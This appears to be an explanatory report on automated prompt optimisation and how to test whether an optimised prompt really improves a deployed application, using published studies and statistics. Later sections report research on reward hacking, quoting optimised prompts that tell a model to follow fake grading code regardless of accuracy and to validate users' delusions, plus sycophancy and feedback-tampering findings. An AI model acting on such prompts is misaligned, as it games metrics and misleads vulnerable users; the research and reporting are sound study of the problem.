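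Format rules explain another part of the gains. On MATH-500, Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA added 5.6 points on DeepSeek and 7.6 on Qwen. They examined every DeepSeek answer whose score changed, and found that GEPA's prompt had fixed 18 and broken four. In 12 of the 18, the model had used up its 4,096-token limit without giving an answer. In the other six, it had given the right answer in the wrong form, such as "106" instead of "106°". They found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty mathematics.

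These improvements are still useful for an application that needs a complete answer in an exact form. But a developer could have fixed some of the failures by raising the token limit or accepting equivalent answers. The explanation may not account for Qwen's larger gain, because the researchers did not examine its answers in the same way.

The feedback given to the optimiser matters as well as the number of examples. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used only 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, about as little data as Zhang and colleagues had. They optimised a GPT-5.4 agent that writes reports with citations, and gave GEPA feedback on which aspects of each citation had failed and why. On 500 test tasks about topics not used in the search, the agent's score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three searches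 with different seeds all produced significant gains, averaging 0.107.

When Lumer and colleagues replaced the detailed feedback with a single number, the optimised prompts did worse than the original on new topics. For the shop, a sentence from staff about why a reply was wrong may therefore help more than several extra labels. Lumer and colleagues also wrote out the successful strategy by hand and reproduced most of the gain. A tool could pass such a strategy on to developers of similar agents without repeating the search.

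Independent tests that run only a short search may also understate what GEPA can do. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), GEPA's HotpotQA score with Qwen3-8B rose from 0.40 after 600 calls to 0.53 after 2,400 and 0.57 after 16,700. The last increase was only four points for about seven times as many calls.

Dumitrescu and colleagues tested GEPA on real tasks with agents that use business software, with GPT-5 as both the proposer and the task model. The table lists four tasks in order of their original scores.

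| Task | Original prompt | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | 44.0 | 70.0 |
| Looking up insurance claims | 57.3 | 90.3 |
| Routing customer-support requests | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Answering product questions | 83.7 | 73.3 |

The two weakest agents improved greatly, but the strongest got worse. The researchers gave GEPA the same examples for training and validation, which makes it more likely to select a prompt that suits only those examples. A separate validation set might have prevented the loss on product questions. The support-routing task is the closest to the shop's, and neither GEPA nor the researchers' own optimiser found a better prompt for it. Both optimisers' edits kept disrupting the agent's tool calls, so both returned to the original prompt.

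## How much test data does a recommendation need?

A prompt search always produces a winner, even when all its candidates are equally good. Before a tool recommends the winner, it has to test whether the higher score comes from better instructions or from luck with the validation examples. This test requires examples that the search has not used, and often more of them than the search needed.

### Why the winner's score is too high

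Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts on 50 messages, and each prompt would sort 80% of all future messages correctly. On a particular set of 50, a prompt's score varies around 80% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores will be about 1.87 standard errors above the average. The winner would therefore score about 90.6%, which is 10.6 points too high, and the shop would gain nothing by switching to it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it can occur without any training of the model, because it comes from comparing several prompts on the same labelled data.

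The real bias is smaller because all 20 prompts are tested on the same messages. If those messages happen to be easy, every score rises and no prompt gains an advantage. Scores differ only because of messages that some prompts get right and others get wrong. If the prompts' scores were independent, any two prompts would differ in this way on 32% of messages. Rewrites of a single prompt tend to differ less often than that. If they differed on 8% of messages, the expected bias would halve to 5.3 points.

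Giummarra and colleagues estimated how large a gain luck alone could have produced in their searches with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They took the winning prompt's gains and losses on each validation example, subtracted the average gain, and randomly reversed the signs of the remainders to simulate prompts no better than the original. The table compares the best of these simulated prompts with the actual results, in points. SkillOpt, another optimiser, edits a document of instructions that accompanies the prompt.

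| Search | Candidates | Validation examples | Typical best gain from luck | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only the last search did better than luck typically would, and only its gain carried over to the test. But even a large validation gain may not carry over. With Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points in validation on HotpotQA and lost 3.2 points on the test.

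The simulation treats the candidates as independent, which probably exaggerates the effect of luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, avoid this assumption with the Reality Check. They redraw the examples at random thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate every prompt's gain on the same redrawn set. They then subtract each prompt's actual gain, so that on average no prompt is better than the original, and record the largest gain left in each round. The average of these largest gains is the gain to expect from luck. The calculation reuses answers the tool already has, so it needs no more model calls.

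Marchenko and Somov applied it to 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, scoring each prompt on whichever of eight identity groups it handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected from luck alone. Scores for the worst group are especially noisy because each group contains only part of the test data. If the shop cares most about how a prompt performs on its worst category, it needs enough test messages in every category.

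### What a few labels can do

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias directly by scoring prompts on 600 further examples. One of their tasks, Banking77, is close to the shop's, since the model sorts bank customers' messages by what the customer wants. With 16 validation examples and 1,000 rollouts, GEPA's validation score rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was only 1.2. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the apparent gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. With 256 validation examples, the apparent and real gains differed by at most three points.

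GEPA found good prompts even with the small validation set. After 2,250 rollouts, its real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation examples and 19.0 with 256, probably because scoring each prompt on fewer examples let it try about ten times as many prompts. MIPROv2 did need the larger set, gaining 11.4 points on TREC with 256 examples and 5.8 with 16. A developer with few labelled examples may therefore get a better prompt from a search, but cannot tell from the validation score how much better it is.

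With earlier models, a few examples were less useful for choosing a prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) gave versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 five labelled examples for each of 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace. They used the same five examples as demonstrations and to choose among about a dozen prompts. The chosen prompts closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For most of the models, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time, and using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement.

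Perez and colleagues chose among existing prompts for the same simple question. A search that finds a missing format rule can raise accuracy by 20 points or more, and a handful of examples is enough to detect a gain that large. Small differences between reasonable prompts are much harder to detect.

### Which answers changed?

A test set can also show which answers a new prompt fixes and which it breaks. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) count recovered examples, $R$, which went from wrong to right, and regressions, $G$, which went from right to wrong. The net change is $R - G$, and churn is $R + G$. In their optimiser, GPT-5 rewrites the prompt up to three times, and from the second round it receives the examples that its last edit fixed and those it broke.

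The table gives their counts on test examples that the optimiser had not seen. The p-values follow from the counts.

| Benchmark and task model | Test examples | Recovered | Regressed | Net change | Churn | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Privacy, GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +4 | 10 | 0.34 |
| Privacy, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 | 0.002 |
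| Following instructions, GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 | 0.013 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 | 0.34 |
| Exam questions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +9 | 25 | 0.11 |

In five of the nine rows, churn was at least five times the size of the net change. On the hearsay questions, GPT-4o-mini got one fewer question right overall, but 17 of its 49 answers changed between right and wrong.

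Some answers would have changed even under the same prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged instruction-following prompt twice on the same 42 examples, one result changed. Ten changed with the edited prompt for GPT-4o-mini, so randomness is unlikely to explain most of the changes in that row.

Across the 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 on the test. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of the searches, but in three of those 12 the edited prompt got one fewer test example right than the original. Choosing prompts by validation score explains only part of the gap between the two gains, because the optimiser also saw the validation examples and could tailor its edits to them. In eight of the searches, it returned the last prompt it wrote, whether or not that prompt had the best validation score.

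Mitra and Mahmud also tested an earlier version of their optimiser with and without access to the test questions. On 64 hearsay questions, it reached 95.3% with access and 73.4% without, so a test set is of little use once the optimiser has had access to it.

### Could luck explain the difference?

The p-values in the table come from the exact McNemar test, which compares two prompts on the same examples. It ignores every example whose result did not change. If the prompts are equally accurate, each remaining example is as likely to be a recovery as a regression, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

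$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{\min(R,G)} \binom{R+G}{k} \frac{1}{2^{R+G}}$$

with a maximum of 1.

Twelve recoveries and two regressions can be treated as 14 coin tosses, which have 16,384 possible sequences. Of these, 106 contain two regressions or fewer, a probability of about 0.0065. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction gives 0.013, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With 31 recoveries and 23 regressions, p is about 0.34, so a split at least this uneven would occur in about a third of such tests even if the prompts were equally accurate.

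A high p-value does not show that two prompts are equally good. In the second case, the net gain is eight examples out of 393, or 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.7. The test cannot tell whether the new prompts are slightly worse or usefully better. (That row combines six exam subjects, each with its own prompt.)

The test is valid for one prompt that the developer chose before seeing the test results. Running it on 20 candidates and reporting the lowest p-value brings back the selection bias. The test also works badly as a filter inside a search. When Hu and Tang required every revision to pass a McNemar test on 16 examples, their searches on TREC ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below searches that accepted any apparent improvement.

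### How many examples?

The number of examples depends on the size of the gain, $d$, and on the share of examples whose correctness changes, $q$. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

If the new prompt fixes 15% of the examples and breaks 10%, the gain is five points ($d$ = 0.05), a quarter of the examples change ($q$ = 0.25), and the test needs about 780 examples. The table shows how quickly this number rises for smaller gains.

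| Gain in accuracy | 10% of examples change | 25% of examples change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 780 |
| 10 points | 75 | 190 |

The exact test needs slightly more examples. With 100 examples, a quarter of which change, the shop could reliably detect only gains of about 14 points or more. Most of Mitra and Mahmud's test sets had fewer than 50 examples so, unsurprisingly, only the two largest gains were statistically significant.

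The shop can skip much of the labelling. If both prompts put a message in the same category, they are either both right or both wrong, so the message cannot affect the McNemar test. Staff need to label only the messages on which the prompts disagree, which might be a little over 200 of the 780. This will show which prompt is better, but not how accurate either one is.

### Can better statistics replace test data?

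*ESPO* treats choosing a prompt as a statistical problem. Its optimiser typically has ten candidate prompts and 30 validation examples. It draws a random sample of 30 from these examples 20 times, with repeats allowed, and picks the candidate that wins most often. On a task of classifying tweets, adding this step to GEPA raised test accuracy from 68.6% to 72.2%. But the complete ESPO system scored 74.8% with 20 draws and 73.8% with one, a difference well within the margin of error.

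Redrawing will probably not help much. It can make the choice less dependent on a few examples, but it does not add any new ones, so a prompt that happens to suit those 30 tweets will probably win most of the redrawn sets too.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, take a more theoretical approach. They calculate a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a prompt's error rate on new inputs that holds with a chosen probability. One standard form is

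$$E(\rho) \leq \hat{E}(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(\rho) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $E(\rho)$ is the error rate of prompt $\rho$ on new inputs, $\hat{E}(\rho)$ is its error rate on the $m$ examples used in the search, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. $P(\rho)$ is the probability that a language model would write this prompt before seeing those examples. A short, natural prompt has a higher probability and therefore a tighter bound. The search has less freedom to fit such a prompt to accidents in the data.

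Madras and colleagues used a related formula and 150 to 300 examples to search for a hate-speech detection prompt with the lowest bound on error. They found "Is this hate speech?", which had a bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. A longer prompt, optimised only for accuracy, had a bound above 100%, which is uninformative, and a test error of 14.1%. The confidence intervals of the two test errors overlap, so the experiment does not show that the shorter prompt was more accurate.

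The theory gives some support for preferring simple prompts, but Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not yet tight enough to be useful on its own. By comparison, if a prompt got 11% of 160 fresh examples wrong, the shop would know its true error rate to within about five points either way.

### A check before recommending a change

A tool could use the following procedure:

1. Before the search, set aside a random sample of real inputs as a test set. Remove any that also appear in the search data, and keep the rest hidden from the optimiser.
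2. Run the search and choose one prompt. Use the Reality Check on the validation scores to estimate how much luck alone could have added. If the winner gained less than that, keep the old prompt.
3. Run the old prompt twice on the test set and the new prompt once. The two runs of the old prompt show how many answers change without any edit.
4. Ask the developer to label the inputs on which the old and new prompts disagree. Count recoveries and regressions, and calculate the McNemar p-value and a confidence interval for the gain.
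5. Recommend the new prompt if the gain is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Report the gain on the test set, not the validation score, and show the developer every regression.
6. If the developer uses these results to revise the prompt, collect a new test set before testing again.

The test applies only to this prompt, not to one that another run of the optimiser might produce, and it covers only what the metric measures. The strict threshold in step 5 makes sense for an application that already works, because a new prompt may break answers that customers rely on. For a new application with no users, the developer can reasonably choose the prompt with the higher test score even if the difference is not significant.

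## What else changes when a prompt is optimised for one score?

A target metric usually covers only part of what a developer wants. The shop's metric counts messages in the right category, but the prompt also requires a JSON object with nothing before or after it. An optimiser can rewrite every sentence of the prompt, and the score doesn't fall if the new version breaks a requirement that the metric doesn't measure.

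### Requirements outside the metric

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on prompts that contained several such requirements. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, but recorded this preregistration in their own code repository rather than with an outside registry.

Two of the three tasks were sets of questions about supplied text, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0. The original prompts for these included four requirements:

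- Reply with a single JSON object and nothing else.
- Cite the titles of the supporting paragraphs, using only titles that appear in the text (HotpotQA only).
- Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain enough information.
- Keep the answer to 20 words.

The optimisers received only the exact-match score, which is the share of answerable questions answered correctly. Ordinary code checked the other requirements. The task model was Claude Haiku 4.5, limited to 200 tokens per reply on these two tasks.

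On HotpotQA, exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, depending on the optimiser, but valid citations fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Haiku correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions with the original prompt, but only 22.2% with MIPROv2's prompts. By the preregistered criterion, all three optimisers broke requirements. The damage was largely confined to HotpotQA. On SQuAD 2.0, the new prompts made Haiku slightly better at declining, and on the third task, IFEval, the score started at 90.8% and barely changed.

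Han and Kim then noticed that violations of different requirements rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a single cause. The optimised prompts had led Haiku to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and many replies reached the 200-token limit before the object appeared. Under the study's rules, a reply with no usable object violated every applicable requirement. Such replies accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations (98%).

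To check this explanation, they reran the same HotpotQA prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The table shows percentages averaged over three searches per optimiser. The citation rows give new violations minus repaired ones, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| HotpotQA | Limit (tokens) | Original | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
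| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| No usable JSON object | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| No usable JSON object | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Net loss of valid citations | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net loss of valid citations | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning before the object | 1,024 | 2.7 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 25.7 |

With the higher limit, citations were slightly better than under the original prompt, and Haiku declined unanswerable questions about as often as before. MIPROv2's prompts went from the least to the most accurate of the three, so the lower limit had also distorted the comparison between optimisers. Han and Kim had not planned this analysis, but it tests the explanation directly.

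Up to 62% of replies still violated the format by beginning with reasoning, although the key phrase of each requirement was still in the prompt in 61 of 63 cases. (A phrase search doesn't show whether another line contradicts the requirement.) The optimisers could favour these prompts because the scorer accepted the first JSON object it found anywhere in a reply. Reasoning therefore didn't lower the score as long as the object fitted within the limit, and it probably helped on questions that require several facts.

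The original prompt also failed the strict format check on about 90% of its HotpotQA replies, mostly because Haiku wrapped the JSON object in code-block markers, which a program can easily strip. Even under the lower limit, the optimised prompts raised the share of pure JSON replies from about 10% to between 19% and 64%. However, more of their replies contained no answer.

If the shop optimises its sorting prompt with a similarly tolerant scorer, the winning prompt might lead the model to write "The parcel is missing, but the customer wants money back, so this is a refund" and then the correct JSON object. If the shop's second program accepts only JSON, it will reject the reply. A program that searches the reply for the object will accept it, unless the reply reaches the length limit before the object is complete.

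The shop can avoid this by scoring candidates with the parser and length limit it uses in production. It can also enforce the format during generation. If reasoning does improve accuracy, the JSON object could include a reasoning field before the category, and the second program would ignore that field. Han and Kim did not test that arrangement. They also used only one task model, and others may be less likely to write out their reasoning.

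### Why two simple safeguards failed

Han and Kim also tried two ways of protecting the requirements. Neither met the standard for success, which was to prevent at least half of the new violations while lowering accuracy by no more than one point.

One safeguard checked the best candidates after each search and rejected any with a net loss on any requirement. On HotpotQA, it rejected all 21 optimised candidates and returned the original prompt every time, which erased the entire accuracy gain. The safeguard tested candidates with the 200-token limit, which made a single fault look like several.

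The rule was also too strict for samples of 150 to 200 validation examples, where one changed answer could disqualify a prompt. In three runs, the original prompt failed when Han and Kim tested it against itself. A higher token limit might not have been enough, because GEPA's and TextGrad's prompts still caused about two more mistakes involving unanswerable questions per 450 test questions. A more workable rule would allow for answers changing when the same prompt runs twice, and would count missing answers separately from broken requirements.

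The other safeguard, applied during the search, gave a score of zero to any reply that broke a requirement and sent the proposer a description of the violation. With GEPA, the share of HotpotQA replies that were pure JSON rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but exact match fell by six points. With TextGrad, exact match fell by 14 points. The restricted prompts from both optimisers were still less accurate than the unrestricted ones when Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens. The restricted prompts produced reasoning less often, which may explain the difference.

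MIPROv2 returned the original prompt in all six of its restricted runs on the two question-answering tasks. Answers from that prompt nearly always broke the format rule, so its starting score was close to zero. A correct answer inside code-block markers scored no higher than a wrong one. Han and Kim could not determine why MIPROv2 adopted none of its new candidates. For the shop, it would be simpler to strip the markers in code and reserve the penalty for faults that code can't repair.

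### Prompts that grow or game the criteria

An optimiser can also satisfy a requirement in a way the developer didn't intend. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) call this "prompt hacking" in *PrefPO*. They separately optimised 148 instruction-following prompts that GPT-4o did not follow reliably. In one case, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences to one for exactly 65. Other optimised prompts lowered a limit of 300 words to 200, or banned words that the original had allowed.

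Asking for 65 sentences is a sensible safety margin if the developer only cares about the minimum, but it makes every text longer than necessary. If the shop limited its replies to 100 words, an optimised prompt might specify 60. Every reply would then pass the length check, but some might leave out the address for returns.

GPT-4.1, acting as judge, flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for hacking, compared with 37% of those from PrefPO, the researchers' own optimiser. PrefPO uses one model to compare the outputs of two prompts and another to rewrite the prompt that did worse. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, and the researchers did not check its hacking verdicts against human ones, so the gap between the two optimisers is better evidence than either percentage.

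TextGrad's prompts were also 14.7 times as long as the originals on average, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO's. On a separate set of reasoning tasks, 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, though some repetition is natural in prompts with several demonstrations in the same layout.

Telling PrefPO to make minimal changes reduced prompt growth to 2.2 times and the hacking rate to 31%. But the share of prompts that GPT-4o followed on all 20 attempts fell from 82.4% to 75.7%, while TextGrad reached 84.5%. This suggests that some of the extra text, or some of the hacking, was probably raising the score.

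### Searching for several goals at once

If prompt length matters, developers can make it a second goal of the search. *CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimiser with one component that improves prompts and another that shortens them. It keeps a varied set of prompts, favouring those that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and length. After seeing the scores, the developer can choose between, say, a short prompt and a slightly more accurate long one. If accuracy and length were combined into a single score, the developer would have to decide in advance how many tokens a point of accuracy is worth.

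When Kumar and colleagues removed the shortening component, the shortest acceptable prompt for BeaverTails, a content-safety task, grew from 512 tokens to 1,013, with no gain in the best score. On GoEmotions, where the model labels emotions in short texts, it grew from 563 tokens to 2,130, but the best score rose from 37 to 41, so the extra length may have helped. These figures come from single runs. CRAFT had the best overall ranking across six tasks, though some rivals found shorter prompts.

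Goals that all depend on the model's judgement may be harder to combine. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) used TextGrad to try to improve a prompt for grading summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They tested five ways of dividing the work, from a separate search for each criterion to a joint search for all four, and ran each with and without a validation check. With Qwen3 models, six of the ten configurations never improved on the original prompt, which just asked for a rating from 1 to 5.

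When the proposer had to criticise the results on all four criteria in one call, its advice became vague. Another model rated how closely the advice focused on one criterion, and the average rating fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10.

The second problem appeared when the researchers combined the best instruction for each of the four criteria, found in separate searches, into one prompt. The correlation with human ratings fell to 0.220, compared with 0.305 for the separately optimised prompts and 0.284 for the original. The instructions for fluency had grown to about 800 tokens, while those for relevance still had about four. Darshan and Divekar think the long instructions drew the model's attention away from the short ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it by equalising the lengths.

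Stronger models changed the outcome, and with DeepSeek v4 all five arrangements improved. The separate searches gained the most, rising from 0.287 to 0.403, but the prompts that covered all four criteria started at about 0.38 and finished between 0.409 and 0.429. Grading everything together ended up scoring at least as well, so a developer with a strong model has little reason to avoid combined prompts, although three runs on one dataset aren't enough to be sure.

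The shop's goals are easier to separate because code can check the JSON and count the words, so the search can be limited to improving the category and the quality of the reply. Setting a minimum score on a guard metric, as in *SPEAR*, would also be less severe than giving every faulty reply a zero.

### Is gaming easier to spot in a readable prompt?

Training a model by reinforcement learning can also produce reward hacking, where the model exploits a flaw in the score instead of doing the task. But an optimised prompt, unlike a model's weights, is text that people can read before they use it.

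In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether optimising a prompt makes reward hacking easier to detect. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, half of the exam questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the score rewarded the model for following it. In another, the score rewarded the model for endorsing delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI uncritically. In the third, the model had to criticise its own word puzzle solutions, and honest criticism could lower its score.

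They ran GEPA on these tasks and, for comparison, trained the same Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning. A monitoring model then looked for signs of hacking in GEPA's prompts and in the trained models' written reasoning. Among models that hacked often, the prompts revealed the strategy more consistently than the written reasoning did.

Some prompts were blatant. One, for questions that included fake grading code, instructed the model to choose the answer in the code "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". Under that prompt, the model followed 98% of the misleading hints. Biddulph's post on the forum LessWrong about the work, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), quotes another prompt, which instructed the model to "debunk" the suspicions of users who consult professionals and "validate" those of users who take its advice without review.

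A developer can delete such lines, but a habit stored in a model's weights is much harder to remove. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the lines that described hacking, hacking decreased and performance on the intended task improved. They could also cut prompts to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of the score, without making the hacking harder to detect.

The experiment's design favoured prompts in some respects. Most of the runs told the proposer to look for hacks, because the models tended not to suggest them otherwise, although a comparison without that instruction also came out in favour of prompts. The hacks chosen need no written reasoning, which makes them the hardest to detect by reading a model's reasoning. The model that cleaned the prompts was told which hack to remove, while a developer may not know that the metric has a flaw.

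A prompt can also encourage hacking without describing it. One prompt called for jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model began supporting users' delusions with pseudoscience. A prompt also doesn't have to mention a fault that the model already has. In an early version of the puzzle task, the model rarely criticised its own work under any prompt, so GEPA's prompts didn't have to discourage self-criticism.

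Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that a readable prompt doesn't make a model's behaviour predictable, even though developers can inspect it, compare versions and restore an old one. In one production system Wahi cites, another model judged the output. Adding the judge's preferred vocabulary to the prompt raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Someone reading the new prompt could have seen the vocabulary, but would have needed to know the judge's preferences to recognise why it raised the pass rate.

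Han and Kim's results support the same conclusion. A reviewer would usually have found the JSON rule still in the prompt, but would have had to run the prompt to see the effect on the replies.

Some optimised prompts are unreadable, such as the incoherent ones from *RLPrompt*. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) report in *BayesPrompt* that searching for the tokens that make a desired answer most probable also consistently produces incoherent prompts. In a post, Biddulph does not expect them from optimisers like GEPA unless someone trains the proposer to write obscurely.

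Harmful instructions can also come from outside. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, found that tampering with an optimiser's feedback was much more likely to cause unsafe behaviour than tampering with the queries alone. A simple defence reduced the risk from one kind of attack without making the system less useful. If the shop feeds customers' ratings or comments into a search, it should treat them as untrusted input and have someone read the resulting prompt and a sample of the replies it produces before using the prompt.

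## Do recommended prompts make deployed applications more reliable?

The best evidence would come from a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new prompt and changes nothing else. Comparing the two prompts on a company's own data is weaker evidence, because it leaves out how users react. A company's report that quality rose after a launch is weaker still if there was no control group, since other things may have changed at the same time.

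Live experiments on automatically written prompts are very rare, partly because few teams use optimisers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed the makers of 53 deployed agents, and only 9% used a prompt optimiser. People wrote the prompts for 79% of the agents, sometimes with a language model's help. One of the 20 teams interviewed in more depth had explored automatic optimisation.

### Live experiments

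Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report a live experiment on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Their optimiser uses agents that write and run code to find patterns in thousands of recent conversations, then proposes new system prompts, which clinical experts review. For about 48 hours, Slingshot randomly assigns users to the current prompt or one of up to three new ones. It then adopts the prompt that most increases the share of users who return the next day, provided that unsafe or sycophantic replies have not become more common.

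Seven of the eight rounds produced a new prompt, and multiplying the measured gains gives a total increase of 29.4%. The winner's curse makes this figure too high. Zhu and colleagues corrected for it by moving each result towards 1.02%, the average effect of all 19 prompts they had tested, and moving the noisiest results furthest. This reduced the first round's gain from 5.91% to 1.63% and the total to 13.2% (95% interval 4.4% to 22.7%). The true interval is wider because the calculation treats the average as known exactly. Only two rounds gave a convincing result on their own.

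The experiment is good evidence that a new prompt can change what users do, but users returning the next day doesn't show that they got reliable answers. A chatbot might also bring people back by flattering them. In the fourth round, the company rejected a prompt that favoured brevity. Its effect on retention was acceptable, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% under the current prompt. Safety violations under the adopted prompts never exceeded 0.04% of messages, so the gain did not come with more unsafe replies.

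Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, reports larger gains in live use, but they are harder to attribute to prompts. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. It looks up the customer's details and the tracking data, follows a routine based on the instructions for human staff, and can order a replacement card.

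Nubank used GEPA on the prompts for its judge models, which check conversations for particular failures. It did not use GEPA to write this agent's prompt. Three analysts labelled each conversation and explained their decisions, and GEPA received the explanations as feedback. The table shows how often the judges, running on GPT-4.1 Mini, matched the analysts' majority label on test conversations.

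| What the judge checks | Always choosing the commoner label (%) | Short manual prompt (%) | GEPA's prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Collecting the delivery address | 77.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| Checking delivery data | 56.6 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Concise replies | 51.1 | 74.0 | 76.9 |

GEPA improved all four manual prompts, though these were only a starting point. It expanded the address prompt from about 12 lines to about 80, adding rules such as accepting a customer's confirmation of the address on file. The address test had only about 27 conversations, and GEPA's prompt labelled three more of them correctly than always choosing the more common label would have.

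Nubank used the judges to reject weak versions of the agent before testing the others on customers. The best versions scored 37 points higher than the first on a survey that asks customers right after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human agent rose by 29 percentage points. But the first version could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person. Later versions had new instructions and could also track deliveries, reissue cards and detect frustration. Nubank did not test these changes separately, so its results don't show how many of the 37 points came from the prompt.

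The optimised judges may still have helped Nubank choose what to launch. Versions in which the judges flagged fewer failures tended to get higher customer scores. This is encouraging, but new tools would improve both figures even if the judges were mediocre.

### Offline tests and company reports

The clearest improvement in reliability is among Dropbox's results. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, describe a prompt for rating how relevant a document is to a search, on a scale from 1 to 5. Other programs read the rating from a JSON object. With the original prompt, 358 of 856 replies from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, were malformed. A prompt from MIPROv2 reduced this to nine.

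Dropbox did not compare this with enforcing the format during generation, which might have worked as well without a search. Gemma's ratings remained too inaccurate for Dropbox's most demanding uses. In early experiments, the optimiser copied usernames and phrases from the examples into the prompt, and sometimes changed the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4, so Dropbox had to add rules against both.

Dropbox later used GEPA to optimise the system prompt of its chat agent. In *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, Jumani and Meyerzon (2026) describe how GEPA ran each candidate prompt on past internal chats, and judges calibrated against human ratings scored the answers. After launch, Dropbox reported 26% fewer incomplete answers and 5.4% lower token usage. The post does not describe a randomised comparison at launch. It also omits the original rate of incomplete answers,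 so the 26% reduction could be a fall from 10% of answers to 7.4% or from 1% to 0.74%, and users would notice the first far more. GEPA had also optimised the prompt for the judges' scores, so part of the gain may reflect biases in their scoring.

Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, ran GEPA on a classifier that checks conversations for faulty answers. *Optimizing GEPA for production* (Wang, 2026) reports an improvement of 5–6% on a fixed test set, but the search apparently started from a prompt of only 65 characters. When GPT-4o-mini was the model proposing new prompts, the prompt did not change. Searches with 20 to 100 examples did about 2% better than one with 500, which produced a much longer prompt. There were little more than 600 labelled examples in total, so that difference may have been only a few answers.

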